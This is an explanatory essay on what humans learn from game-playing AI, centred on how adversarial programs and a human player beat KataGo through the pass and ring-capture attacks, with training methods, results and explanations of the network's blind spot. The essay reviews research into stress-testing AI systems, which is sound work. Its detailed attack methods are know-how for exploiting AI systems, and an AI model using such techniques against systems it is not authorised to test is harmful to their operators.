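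The probes show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, Stockfish's concept of imbalance, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has, was readable in the early layers but had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. The probes can also find only the concepts that someone has thought to look for. Most probes stopped improving at about the tenth of the 20 layers. The later layers might be selecting a move, or they might be computing things that have no human name. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits the network's activity into recurring patterns without human labels, and they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger.

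### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for what the probes had missed. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

In each position, tree search provides the line that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that a concept lay behind the choice and that it corresponded to a direction v in one layer's activations. They looked for a v that satisfied

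v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those along a rejected one. In words, v measures something that the chosen line has more of. For things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Among all the vectors that met the conditions, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero.

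This produced a great many vectors, some of them meaningless and others representing ideas that people already had. The researchers kept only those that passed two tests:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
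- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the vectors were kept. A pattern is "novel" here if it is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. Grandmasters may still have thought of the idea before.

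Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
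|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the paper suggests.

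The cause of the gain is even less certain, because the experiment had no human control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles after studying unrelated AlphaZero games, or after studying nothing. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may just have learned that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles and to look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players who look for unobvious ideas every day are less likely to be influenced by such a hint. A control group would have been easy to add in principle, but it is hard to find world champions willing to spend hours on puzzles.

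The scores before teaching are the best evidence that some of AlphaZero's moves are hard to find. World champions missed three-quarters of these moves, and still missed about half after seeing examples. They could follow the ideas when they saw them, and called the ideas "clever" and "not natural".

The concepts are harder to explain than the moves. Schut and colleagues can explain why each sacrifice works, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They describe one concept as roughly the movement of pieces from one side of the board to the other, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, without a name or a rule, as chess players often do. It is therefore unclear whether they learned AlphaZero's concept or a human one that gives some of the same answers.

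The teachability test also limits what the study can show. By design, it excluded anything that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn quickly from a few examples, so it would probably have excluded any knowledge that nobody could teach to a person. The study is evidence that people can learn some machine knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how much they cannot learn.

Programs may be able to do some of the explaining themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that models can now justify their moves in English. A good justification would help a student even if it were unrelated to how the program chose the move, but researchers could learn about the program's concepts from it only if the two were related.

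### Have professional Go players improved?

Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs, and millions of their moves are on record. They used to learn mainly by replaying and discussing top players' games, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes. Since 2017 they have also been able to use a superhuman program to analyze any position.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own preferred move, and defined decision quality as 100 minus the difference, so a move three percentage points worse than KataGo's scored 97. To measure novelty, they found the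 first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the database and subtracted its move number from 60, so earlier departures scored higher.

The quality of professionals' moves barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose steeply. Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game. According to the team's regression, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points after superhuman programs arrived. The first new move of a game had been on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, but afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. Professionals had become much better at finding new moves, or had better ones to copy from the programs.

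Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves, and concluded that memorisation could not explain all of the improvement. Move quality rose even among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have reached a new position by move 21, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

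*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player, disputes all three tests. It argues that Go players memorise sequences for one corner or side, not whole-board positions, and that these sequences hardly affect each other early in the game. In a practice game the author describes, the full position was new by move 7, but at move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised in their local setting. Players also know several moves that programs rate almost equally, so a move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from memory.

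The essay's other main point is that an earlier study by a related team, using almost the same measure, found improvement only up to move 60. A typical game lasts about 240 moves, and the author says a strong player makes perhaps five to ten real decisions in the first 60. If the later moves haven't improved, professionals may have copied the programs' openings without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards.

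The essay is right about the memorisation tests, which treat a new whole-board position as an unfamiliar problem. That is reasonable in chess but not in the opening of a Go game. The essay also helps to show how small the gain is. On its author's computer, changing White's compensation from 7.5 to 6.5 points at the start lowers White's chance of winning from 60 to 44 per cent, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points on each of a player's first 30 moves adds up to 18 percentage points, so professionals seem to reach move 60 about one point of territory better off than their predecessors would have. That can decide a close professional game, but it is much smaller than the gap between a professional and KataGo.

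The claim that players have not improved after move 60 is weaker. The essay reinterprets published results and adds no new statistics. Winning chances are also a poor measure here, because a one-point mistake lowers them a lot in a close game and hardly at all in a lopsided one. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games will be close at move 60, and the same later mistakes will lower winning chances more. Players could then have improved without the measure showing it. *PGD* reports that professionals' average loss per move fell after AlphaGo in points as well as in winning chances. This suggests that the improvement isn't just a product of the measure, but it doesn't settle whether play improved after move 60.

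Professionals may also be playing more difficult games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much parts of the board depend on each other. They placed extra stones at random and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together in KataGo's forecast of who will own each point. They summarized these links in a single number they call strategic tension (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links), which is high when one move can affect many groups and areas at once.

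In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–19 and has stayed high since. Recent professionals play with nearly as much tension as Leela Zero, an open-source Go program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Cerioli and colleagues interpret this as people learning from programs to keep more of the board unsettled instead of simplifying early.

The timing only partly fits that account. In 2008 the best programs still needed large handicaps to beat professionals, so professionals had little reason to copy them, and something else must have started the rise in tension. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily as players get stronger. Random moves produce more of it than professional play does, and beginners produce even more than random moves because they fight everywhere at close quarters. The increase among professionals is interesting mainly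 because it runs against this pattern.

If professionals now face more complicated positions in the middle of the game, making the same number of mistakes as before would be an improvement. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing how many points mistakes after move 60 lost in equally close and tense positions before and after 2016.

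## How can an amateur beat a Go program that beats champions?

KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary games, so it was reasonable for Shin and colleagues to score professionals by how close their moves came to KataGo's. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues announced that they had trained another program to beat KataGo, though it otherwise plays so badly that beginners defeat it. By the following February, Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, had learned an improved version of the method from game records and was beating KataGo without a computer's help.

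### Training against a single opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, that can only place stones or pass, like any other player, but has the advantage of practice. The team assumed that the attacker has a copy of the victim that never changes. The attacker can see the move probabilities and value that the victim's network outputs for any position, but cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a Go program on their own computer has roughly this much access.

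The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. The network they attacked dates from June 2022, according to a player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. Training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a graphics processor made for data centres. In principle, someone could also beat KataGo by training an ordinary program for longer or letting it search more deeply, but that would not reveal any weak spots, so the team tracked how much computing the adversary used.

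The adversary began as a small network with random weights. It trained by playing KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own turns so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A random network loses almost every game to a strong one, so the results alone would teach it very little. But the adversary also had to predict other things, such as who would own each point at the end of the game, and it could learn from those predictions even when it lost.

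The team also changed the tree search. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy network, which is reasonable because the opponent is a copy of itself. When searching, the adversary uses the normal rule for its own turns, but for the victim's turns it picks a reply at random, weighted by the move probabilities from the victim's policy network.

In an invented example, the adversary considers a threat with one good answer, which any beginner would find but KataGo's policy network plays only 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary search would soon find the answer and reject the threat. The adversary's search tries that answer in only about one visit in 50, so it rates the threat as an excellent move, which it would be against KataGo without search.

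This version of the search assumes the victim does no searching, so it underestimates most opponents. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating the victim's search in full, but that multiplies the number of evaluations by the victim's visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. They used the simpler version for training and for most of their tests.

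Finally, the adversary faced a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. The longest curriculum had 28 stages, starting with an early, weak KataGo network and moving through later ones, all playing without search. After that, the network stayed the same and its search increased in steps, mostly doublings, to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary moved on when it won more than half its games, or more than three-quarters in the later stages.

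### The pass attack

The team's first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which Wang and colleagues put at the level of a weak professional. Training it took 20.4 days of V100 GPU time, 0.13 per cent of what KataGo's training had used.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes. The adversary also passes, which ends the game, and the computer scores the board as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

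In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent and predicted a lead of about 134 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

An earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, was even easier to exploit. Without search, it lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

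Many Go players thought KataGo had really won these games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the paper's first version, they pointed out that KataGo would have won easily under human scoring, which removes dead stones. One critic added that KataGo had trained under rules that don't require players to capture dead stones, so the team had judged it by rules it had never learned.

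One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo's training rules remove dead stones only when the groups around them are completely safe, so that the opponent couldn't capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's groups in these games weren't that safe. The author said that KataGo's network receives the rules as input, and that KataGo would have lost under every rule set it has supported that scores the board this way. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily against humans. Another participant noted that KataGo, with some search, finds that passing would lose and plays on. The critic withdrew the claim about the rules.

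A stronger objection in the same discussion is that the policy network is meant to suggest moves for the search, so a mistake that a little search corrects hardly matters in practice. When KataGo had just eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, and at 32 visits the attack stopped working. Almost no one who wants strong play from KataGo runs it with so little search.

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it would not pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patch had little effect on its strength in normal games, where the patched version won 461 of 1,000 against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits per move. But the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The team then trained a new adversary from scratch.

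### How a cyclic attack works

The new adversary exploited a different weakness, in KataGo's judgement of ring-shaped groups. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by getting KataGo to build any large group with few liberties, then surrounding that group with threats. This worked only when KataGo played without search. The adversary began to use mostly rings at about 270 million steps, but it took nearly 500 million steps to win reliably against KataGo when it used search.

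When a ring of black stones surrounds a small white group with no room for two eyes, players normally call the white stones dead and leave them on the board. But they are dead only as long as the ring is safe. Until Black captures them, they also take up space where the ring could have made eyes. If White surrounds the ring from outside, each player races to fill the liberties of the other's surrounded group. If Black loses that race, White captures the entire ring and the "dead" stones survive.

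Wang and colleagues describe one such game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with such poor moves that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 it began building a small square group in one quarter of the board, a shape that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre. The team suspects this made the later moves easier, since a player who is already strong in an area can usually ignore a new stone there.

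KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary surrounded the ring, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo could have escaped at almost any time. Even just before move 189, it had simple moves that would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin, and the team thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189 it could no longer save the ring, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

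In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves. In 25 of the adversary's wins against a version of KataGo using relatively little search, the last chance to save the ring came on average about six moves before the capture. AlphaGo was similarly slow to detect its mistake in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, but it had been much less confident and faced a far more difficult move.

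The adversary gives up most of the board to set up a single capture, so the results tend to be lopsided. *Cyclic attack*, on the website of FAR AI, the research organisation where several team members worked, presents sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary usually wins by more than 100 points, but when the capture fails it loses by even more, in one game by 231.5.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that the team examined, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but played elsewhere. Sometimes this was because its search assumed that KataGo wouldn't defend, but KataGo's own search then found the defence. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected the ring to another group. Most of those moves would also have been normal ways to finish off a won game, so they don't show that KataGo had detected the danger.

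### More search makes the attack harder

With 600 visits per move, the finished adversary had these results against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It played less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo, but games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computing. A version trained with about half as much computing already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

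The result at ten million visits is the most striking but also the least precise, since 50 games are consistent with a true win rate of about 58 to 83 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable against KataGo at that setting, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

More search does help KataGo, though. In a test on ten positions that were its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

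The adversary learned to compensate for this during training. Against KataGo with ten million visits, its traps closed about eight moves before the capture instead of six, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the problem. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The likely reason is that averaging doesn't help when the network makes the same mistake in almost every position the search reaches. Only lines that get close to the capture correct the mistake, and the search is unlikely to follow them when each move leading there looks harmless.

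The adversary played best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more search didn't help it, so its success didn't come from looking further ahead than KataGo.

All these results are for the June 2022 KataGo network. KataGo's developer has since trained newer networks on ring-shaped groups, but FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that variants of the attack still beat the defended versions tested.

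### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also played the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, both with enough search to be superhuman. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

Though small, these percentages are high for such a weak player. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post that explains the attack, one of the paper's authors calculated that someone who won 3.5 per cent of their games against the top-ranked human player would have a rating in the world's top 250.

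Another commenter argued that the low percentages suggested the weakness was specific to KataGo. The same author replied that the adversary's wins against the other programs also came from capturing rings, and that Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand in the same way. The commenter then withdrew the claim. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000. Leela Zero seems to have much the same weakness as KataGo, and the adversary probably did badly against Leela Zero because it had trained against a different program.

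Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Press reports called Pelrine an amateur, as in Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, while the paper calls him a Go expert, and both are true. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. The Financial Times placed Pelrine "one level below the top amateur ranking". The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at 6 dan, based on its author's reading of the American ratings database, and compares this to an international master in chess, the title below grandmaster. He is far stronger than most Go players, but he isn't a professional and would have no realistic chance against KataGo in a normal game.

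Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave the same program three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

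The team published the main stages of four of his games:

| Opponent | Move by which Pelrine had started the inside group | Move by which he had surrounded the ring | Move at which the program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

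The attack doesn't depend on memorising a particular sequence. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had so many gaps that the program could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured some of the surrounding stones, but it did neither.

In the blog post's recipe for human players, the human builds a small group in the program's area, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn. The human then starts filling those stones' liberties, even if the race looks hopeless on a normal count, because the program will often play elsewhere. The human also needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

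The post's author thinks most readers still couldn't do it, because it takes sound basic skills. But a much weaker player than Pelrine may have managed it before his games became news. In RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another forum member says a 5-kyu player had reported succeeding two months earlier. A rank of 5 kyu is ten grades below 6 dan, roughly that of an ordinary club player. This second-hand report about one player doesn't establish how well the attack works at that level.

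Some of the post's readers doubted that Pelrine's wins should count as a human beating the program, since another program had found the strategy using considerable computing power. The author replied that a chess player who beats Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, with an opening idea from a computer has still beaten Carlsen. That describes the result fairly, but the readers were right that finding the attack was much harder than using it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, writes in RobertJasiek's thread that he had known since about 2020 or 2021 that several programs misjudged ring-shaped groups. But such groups are very rare in normal games, and until the adversary did it, nobody knew that an opponent could make KataGo build them in game after game.

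### The adversary loses to beginners

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human beginners, and beginners beat the adversary. A set of players like this is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings show how strange this is. Winning 973 games out of 1,000 corresponds to a lead of

400 · log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 points

over KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with even 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500 on a scale where the best human player had 3,845. Adding the two leads would put the adversary at least 1,270 points above the best human, who could then expect to win about one game in 1,500.

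In fact, Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. He also beat the pass-attack adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The team then let the public play the ring-building adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. To fit all these results, the ratings R would have to satisfy

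R(adversary) > R(KataGo) > R(best human) > R(novice) > R(adversary)

which is impossible.

The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict human moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary's methods don't even transfer well from one KataGo network to another. It did well against KataGo by playing moves that only work if the opponent fails to respond.

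A beginner may be harder to trick in this way than a strong program. As the adversary improved against strong KataGo networks, it got worse against a very early, weak one. After comparing the games, the team suggests that the weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its group, even though it was no better at detecting the traps. A stronger player takes bigger points elsewhere, which is right as long as the group really is safe.

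Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C too. If so, results involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly fit a single ranking. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception, but it doesn't show that cycles are common among players who are trying to play well in general, since it came to light only after a program had trained specifically to beat KataGo.

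### Exploitability

Exploitability measures what an Elo rating leaves out, which is how a fixed player does against the opponent that suits it least. For a player σ, it is

exploitability(σ) = max over all opponents τ of u(τ, σ) − v

where u(τ, σ) is the average result that τ gets against σ, and v is the result that τ would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then v is ½. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and the highest possible value is ½.

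To calculate a program's exploitability exactly, researchers have to find its best possible opponent. They can do this in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. However, the win rate of any known opponent, minus 0.5, gives a minimum. One opponent wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

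Exploitability alone is less informative than it looks. Suppose a program always makes the same move in the same position, and an opponent can steer it into at least one mistake that turns a win into a loss. The best possible opponent would do that every time and never lose, so the program's exploitability would be ½, the maximum, no matter how rarely it made mistakes in ordinary play. Nobody plays Go perfectly, so nearly every fixed player would score close to the maximum. Players differ more in how hard the winning strategy against them is to find and use.

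Wang and colleagues built on *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020), which had introduced the idea of an attacker that takes part in the game as another player. The victims in that paper were simulated robots that performed below human level, and the adversary could often win by causing small changes in what the victim did. There was reason to hope that a superhuman program trained by self-play would be harder to beat this way, because it has spent its whole training facing an opponent that tries to win. Idealised forms of self-play have been mathematically proven to approach unexploitable play, but that proof doesn't cover the practical version that trained KataGo.

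In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) worked on the same problem in parallel. They too trained an AlphaZero-style program, used the victim's own policy in its search, and gradually increased the victim's search during training. The victim was a private copy of AlphaZero for Go. Their program won 90 per cent of games when the victim did not search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits, so the victim's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.15.

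That victim's strength is hard to judge because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with three other players, and their estimates range from around the world's 300th-best player to slightly better than the best. Timbers and colleagues therefore showed that the method works against a very strong Go program, though possibly not a superhuman one. KataGo, by contrast, is undoubtedly better than every human in ordinary play at the search levels that Wang and colleagues tested, and because its code is public, other people could repeat the attack.

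## Why do Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups, and why has retraining not cured it?

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks its network learned a way of judging groups that works for almost every shape but fails for large rings. Wang and colleagues published a short version of this hypothesis with their attack, and Wu later explained it at length to other players. He inferred it from how such networks work and hasn't found the method inside KataGo's network. He put his confidence in the general idea at over 70 per cent.

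### Counting liberties around a ring

The KataGo network that lost to the adversary is convolutional, a design borrowed from image recognition. It holds a set of numbers for each point on the board, and each of its dozens of layers combines those numbers with the ones at surrounding points. Information about a distant stone therefore moves one step per layer. KataGo also mixes in some whole-board averages, but those averages don't show which stones belong to the same group.

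Wu suggests that the network learned in training to pass along running totals of liberties. In a line of 20 black stones with only three liberties in total, each point adds its own liberties to the total it receives and passes the result to the next point. This happens in both directions, so at any stone, its own liberties plus the totals from its left and right correctly add up to three. The totals stop at the ends of the line.

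If the line is bent into a square ring with six stones along each side, it still has 20 stones and three liberties, but it no longer has ends, so the totals keep going round. After 20 layers every liberty has travelled all the way round the ring, and the network counts it again. After 40 layers it has gone round twice in each direction, and a point that adds up everything it has received gets about twelve liberties instead of three. A group with twelve liberties wins most capturing races, so defending it seems unnecessary.

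Programmers make the same mistake when they write a routine to explore connected points but don't have it list the ones it has visited. The routine works on any branching shape but fails on a loop. Keeping the list takes extra memory, and Wu argues that training did little to make the network devote capacity to it. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common in the training games, and a few layers can recognise them. He estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional Go, a notable case comes up every few years and makes the Go news.

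The best evidence that the ring itself matters is that KataGo judges the position correctly after a small edit that leaves Black's stones surrounding the white group but no longer linked in a loop. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ only in the colour of one or two stones, or in one stone moved by one space. Breaking the ring left the best move, the liberties and the fate of every group unchanged, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions completely differently. A critic of Wu's idea pointed out that KataGo solves other problems with surrounded groups. Wu replied that this supports his idea, because only the loop distinguishes the problems KataGo gets wrong.

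This shows that loops cause the error, but not that the network double-counts liberties. Ordinary code gives KataGo's network the liberty counts of groups close to capture, so the network doesn't have to do all the counting itself. That could explain why its estimated winning chances often collapse only at the last moment. Before then, the network has to judge whether the ring can make eyes, connect to another group or win a race, and a relay could count any of these advantages twice.

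### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer outputs. A layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board.

The researchers gave the same ring position to the original network and to a later version trained on such positions. They also gave the original network a position with a ring and then the same position with the ring broken. In both comparisons, the same two or three channels at layer 26 stood out, with differences across the entire board. These channels barely changed when the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and they changed only faintly when the ring was safe anyway.

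Something at layer 26 therefore depends on whether a group forms a loop, which fits Wu's account but would fit several others too. The retrained networks begin to diverge from the original some layers earlier, most clearly from about layer 21, so Wang and colleagues think the error may start before layer 26 and just be most visible there. A more direct test would be to change these channels and see whether KataGo's judgement of the ring changes. They suggest this kind of intervention but didn't try it.

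### Is the convolutional design to blame?

If the relay is the problem, a network without one might do better. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw on every other patch within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would be less vulnerable.

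With 65,536 visits per move, the transformer played at about the level of the best professionals. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after Ryan Li chose the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously complicated corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed that sequence, until Wu added positions from it to the training.

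The transformer also misjudged rings. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the newer programs to attack.

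The transformer lost to the attack even on 13 by 13 boards, so the problem may not be that its 16 layers were too few to analyse a ring on a full-sized board. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a position on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged badly. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7 per cent. A lack of training doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the transformer became vulnerable early on and stayed vulnerable as it got stronger.

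Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, and conclude that convolution is not. A program that only plays against a copy of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. However, another experiment suggests that neither convolution nor self-play is the whole explanation.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, and compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same number of blocks. For the full-sized board, both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from that adversary's games. The adversary won 70 per cent of its games against the convolutional network and 24 per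 cent against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the convolutional network.

The design of the network therefore matters. But the convolutional network misjudged rings even though it had never played against itself, so a program doesn't need self-play to acquire this weakness. Large vulnerable rings are very rare both in games between strong people and in games between copies of KataGo. That makes the second half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples, better supported than the first. Convolution may make the wrong shortcut easier to learn, but a transformer can learn a wrong one too if its training games almost never penalise it.

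ResTNet's 24 per cent is weak evidence of its worst-case strength, since Ju and colleagues report no adversary trained against it. The pure transformer looked even safer than ResTNet until Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against it.

### Why looking ahead doesn't correct the mistake

Tree search could correct the network's error only by reaching the capture, and it rarely follows the harmless-looking moves that lead there.

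Even after the search finds one line that ends in the capture, it has to refute KataGo's other useless defences separately, because the network rates the positions they lead to as winning for KataGo too. Suppose KataGo is deciding whether to defend its ring or take points elsewhere, and that if it plays elsewhere, the capture takes eight more moves, four by each side. With ten plausible replies at each of KataGo's four turns, there are 10,000 lines to refute, and with 30 there are 810,000. The search can skip some of these, but until it has dealt with most of them, taking points elsewhere still looks best.

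KataGo needs a lot of search to see even short traps. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which its last chance to save the ring came only three moves before the capture. KataGo got all six wrong with 5,000 visits, solved two with 50,000, and solved five with 500,000. The sixth took between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. Most club players would see the solutions at a glance. An amateur worried about the ring can usually capture the small group inside it, which has few liberties and no defense.

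Search has the same trouble with a position without any rings that Wang and colleagues made by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them all. Whenever White plays in a gap between two columns, Black only has to connect those two immediately. A beginner who understood this rule could follow it to the end without looking ahead, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. The researchers suspect that the strategy is hard for KataGo because one lapse anywhere in a long sequence loses the game.

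### Training on ring positions

Wu had already fixed other weaknesses in KataGo. He dealt with ladders by adding code that reads them and passes the result to the network, and with the Flying Dagger by adding positions to the training. Writing code for every kind of fight involving a ring would be much harder, so he added positions to the training for these fights too.

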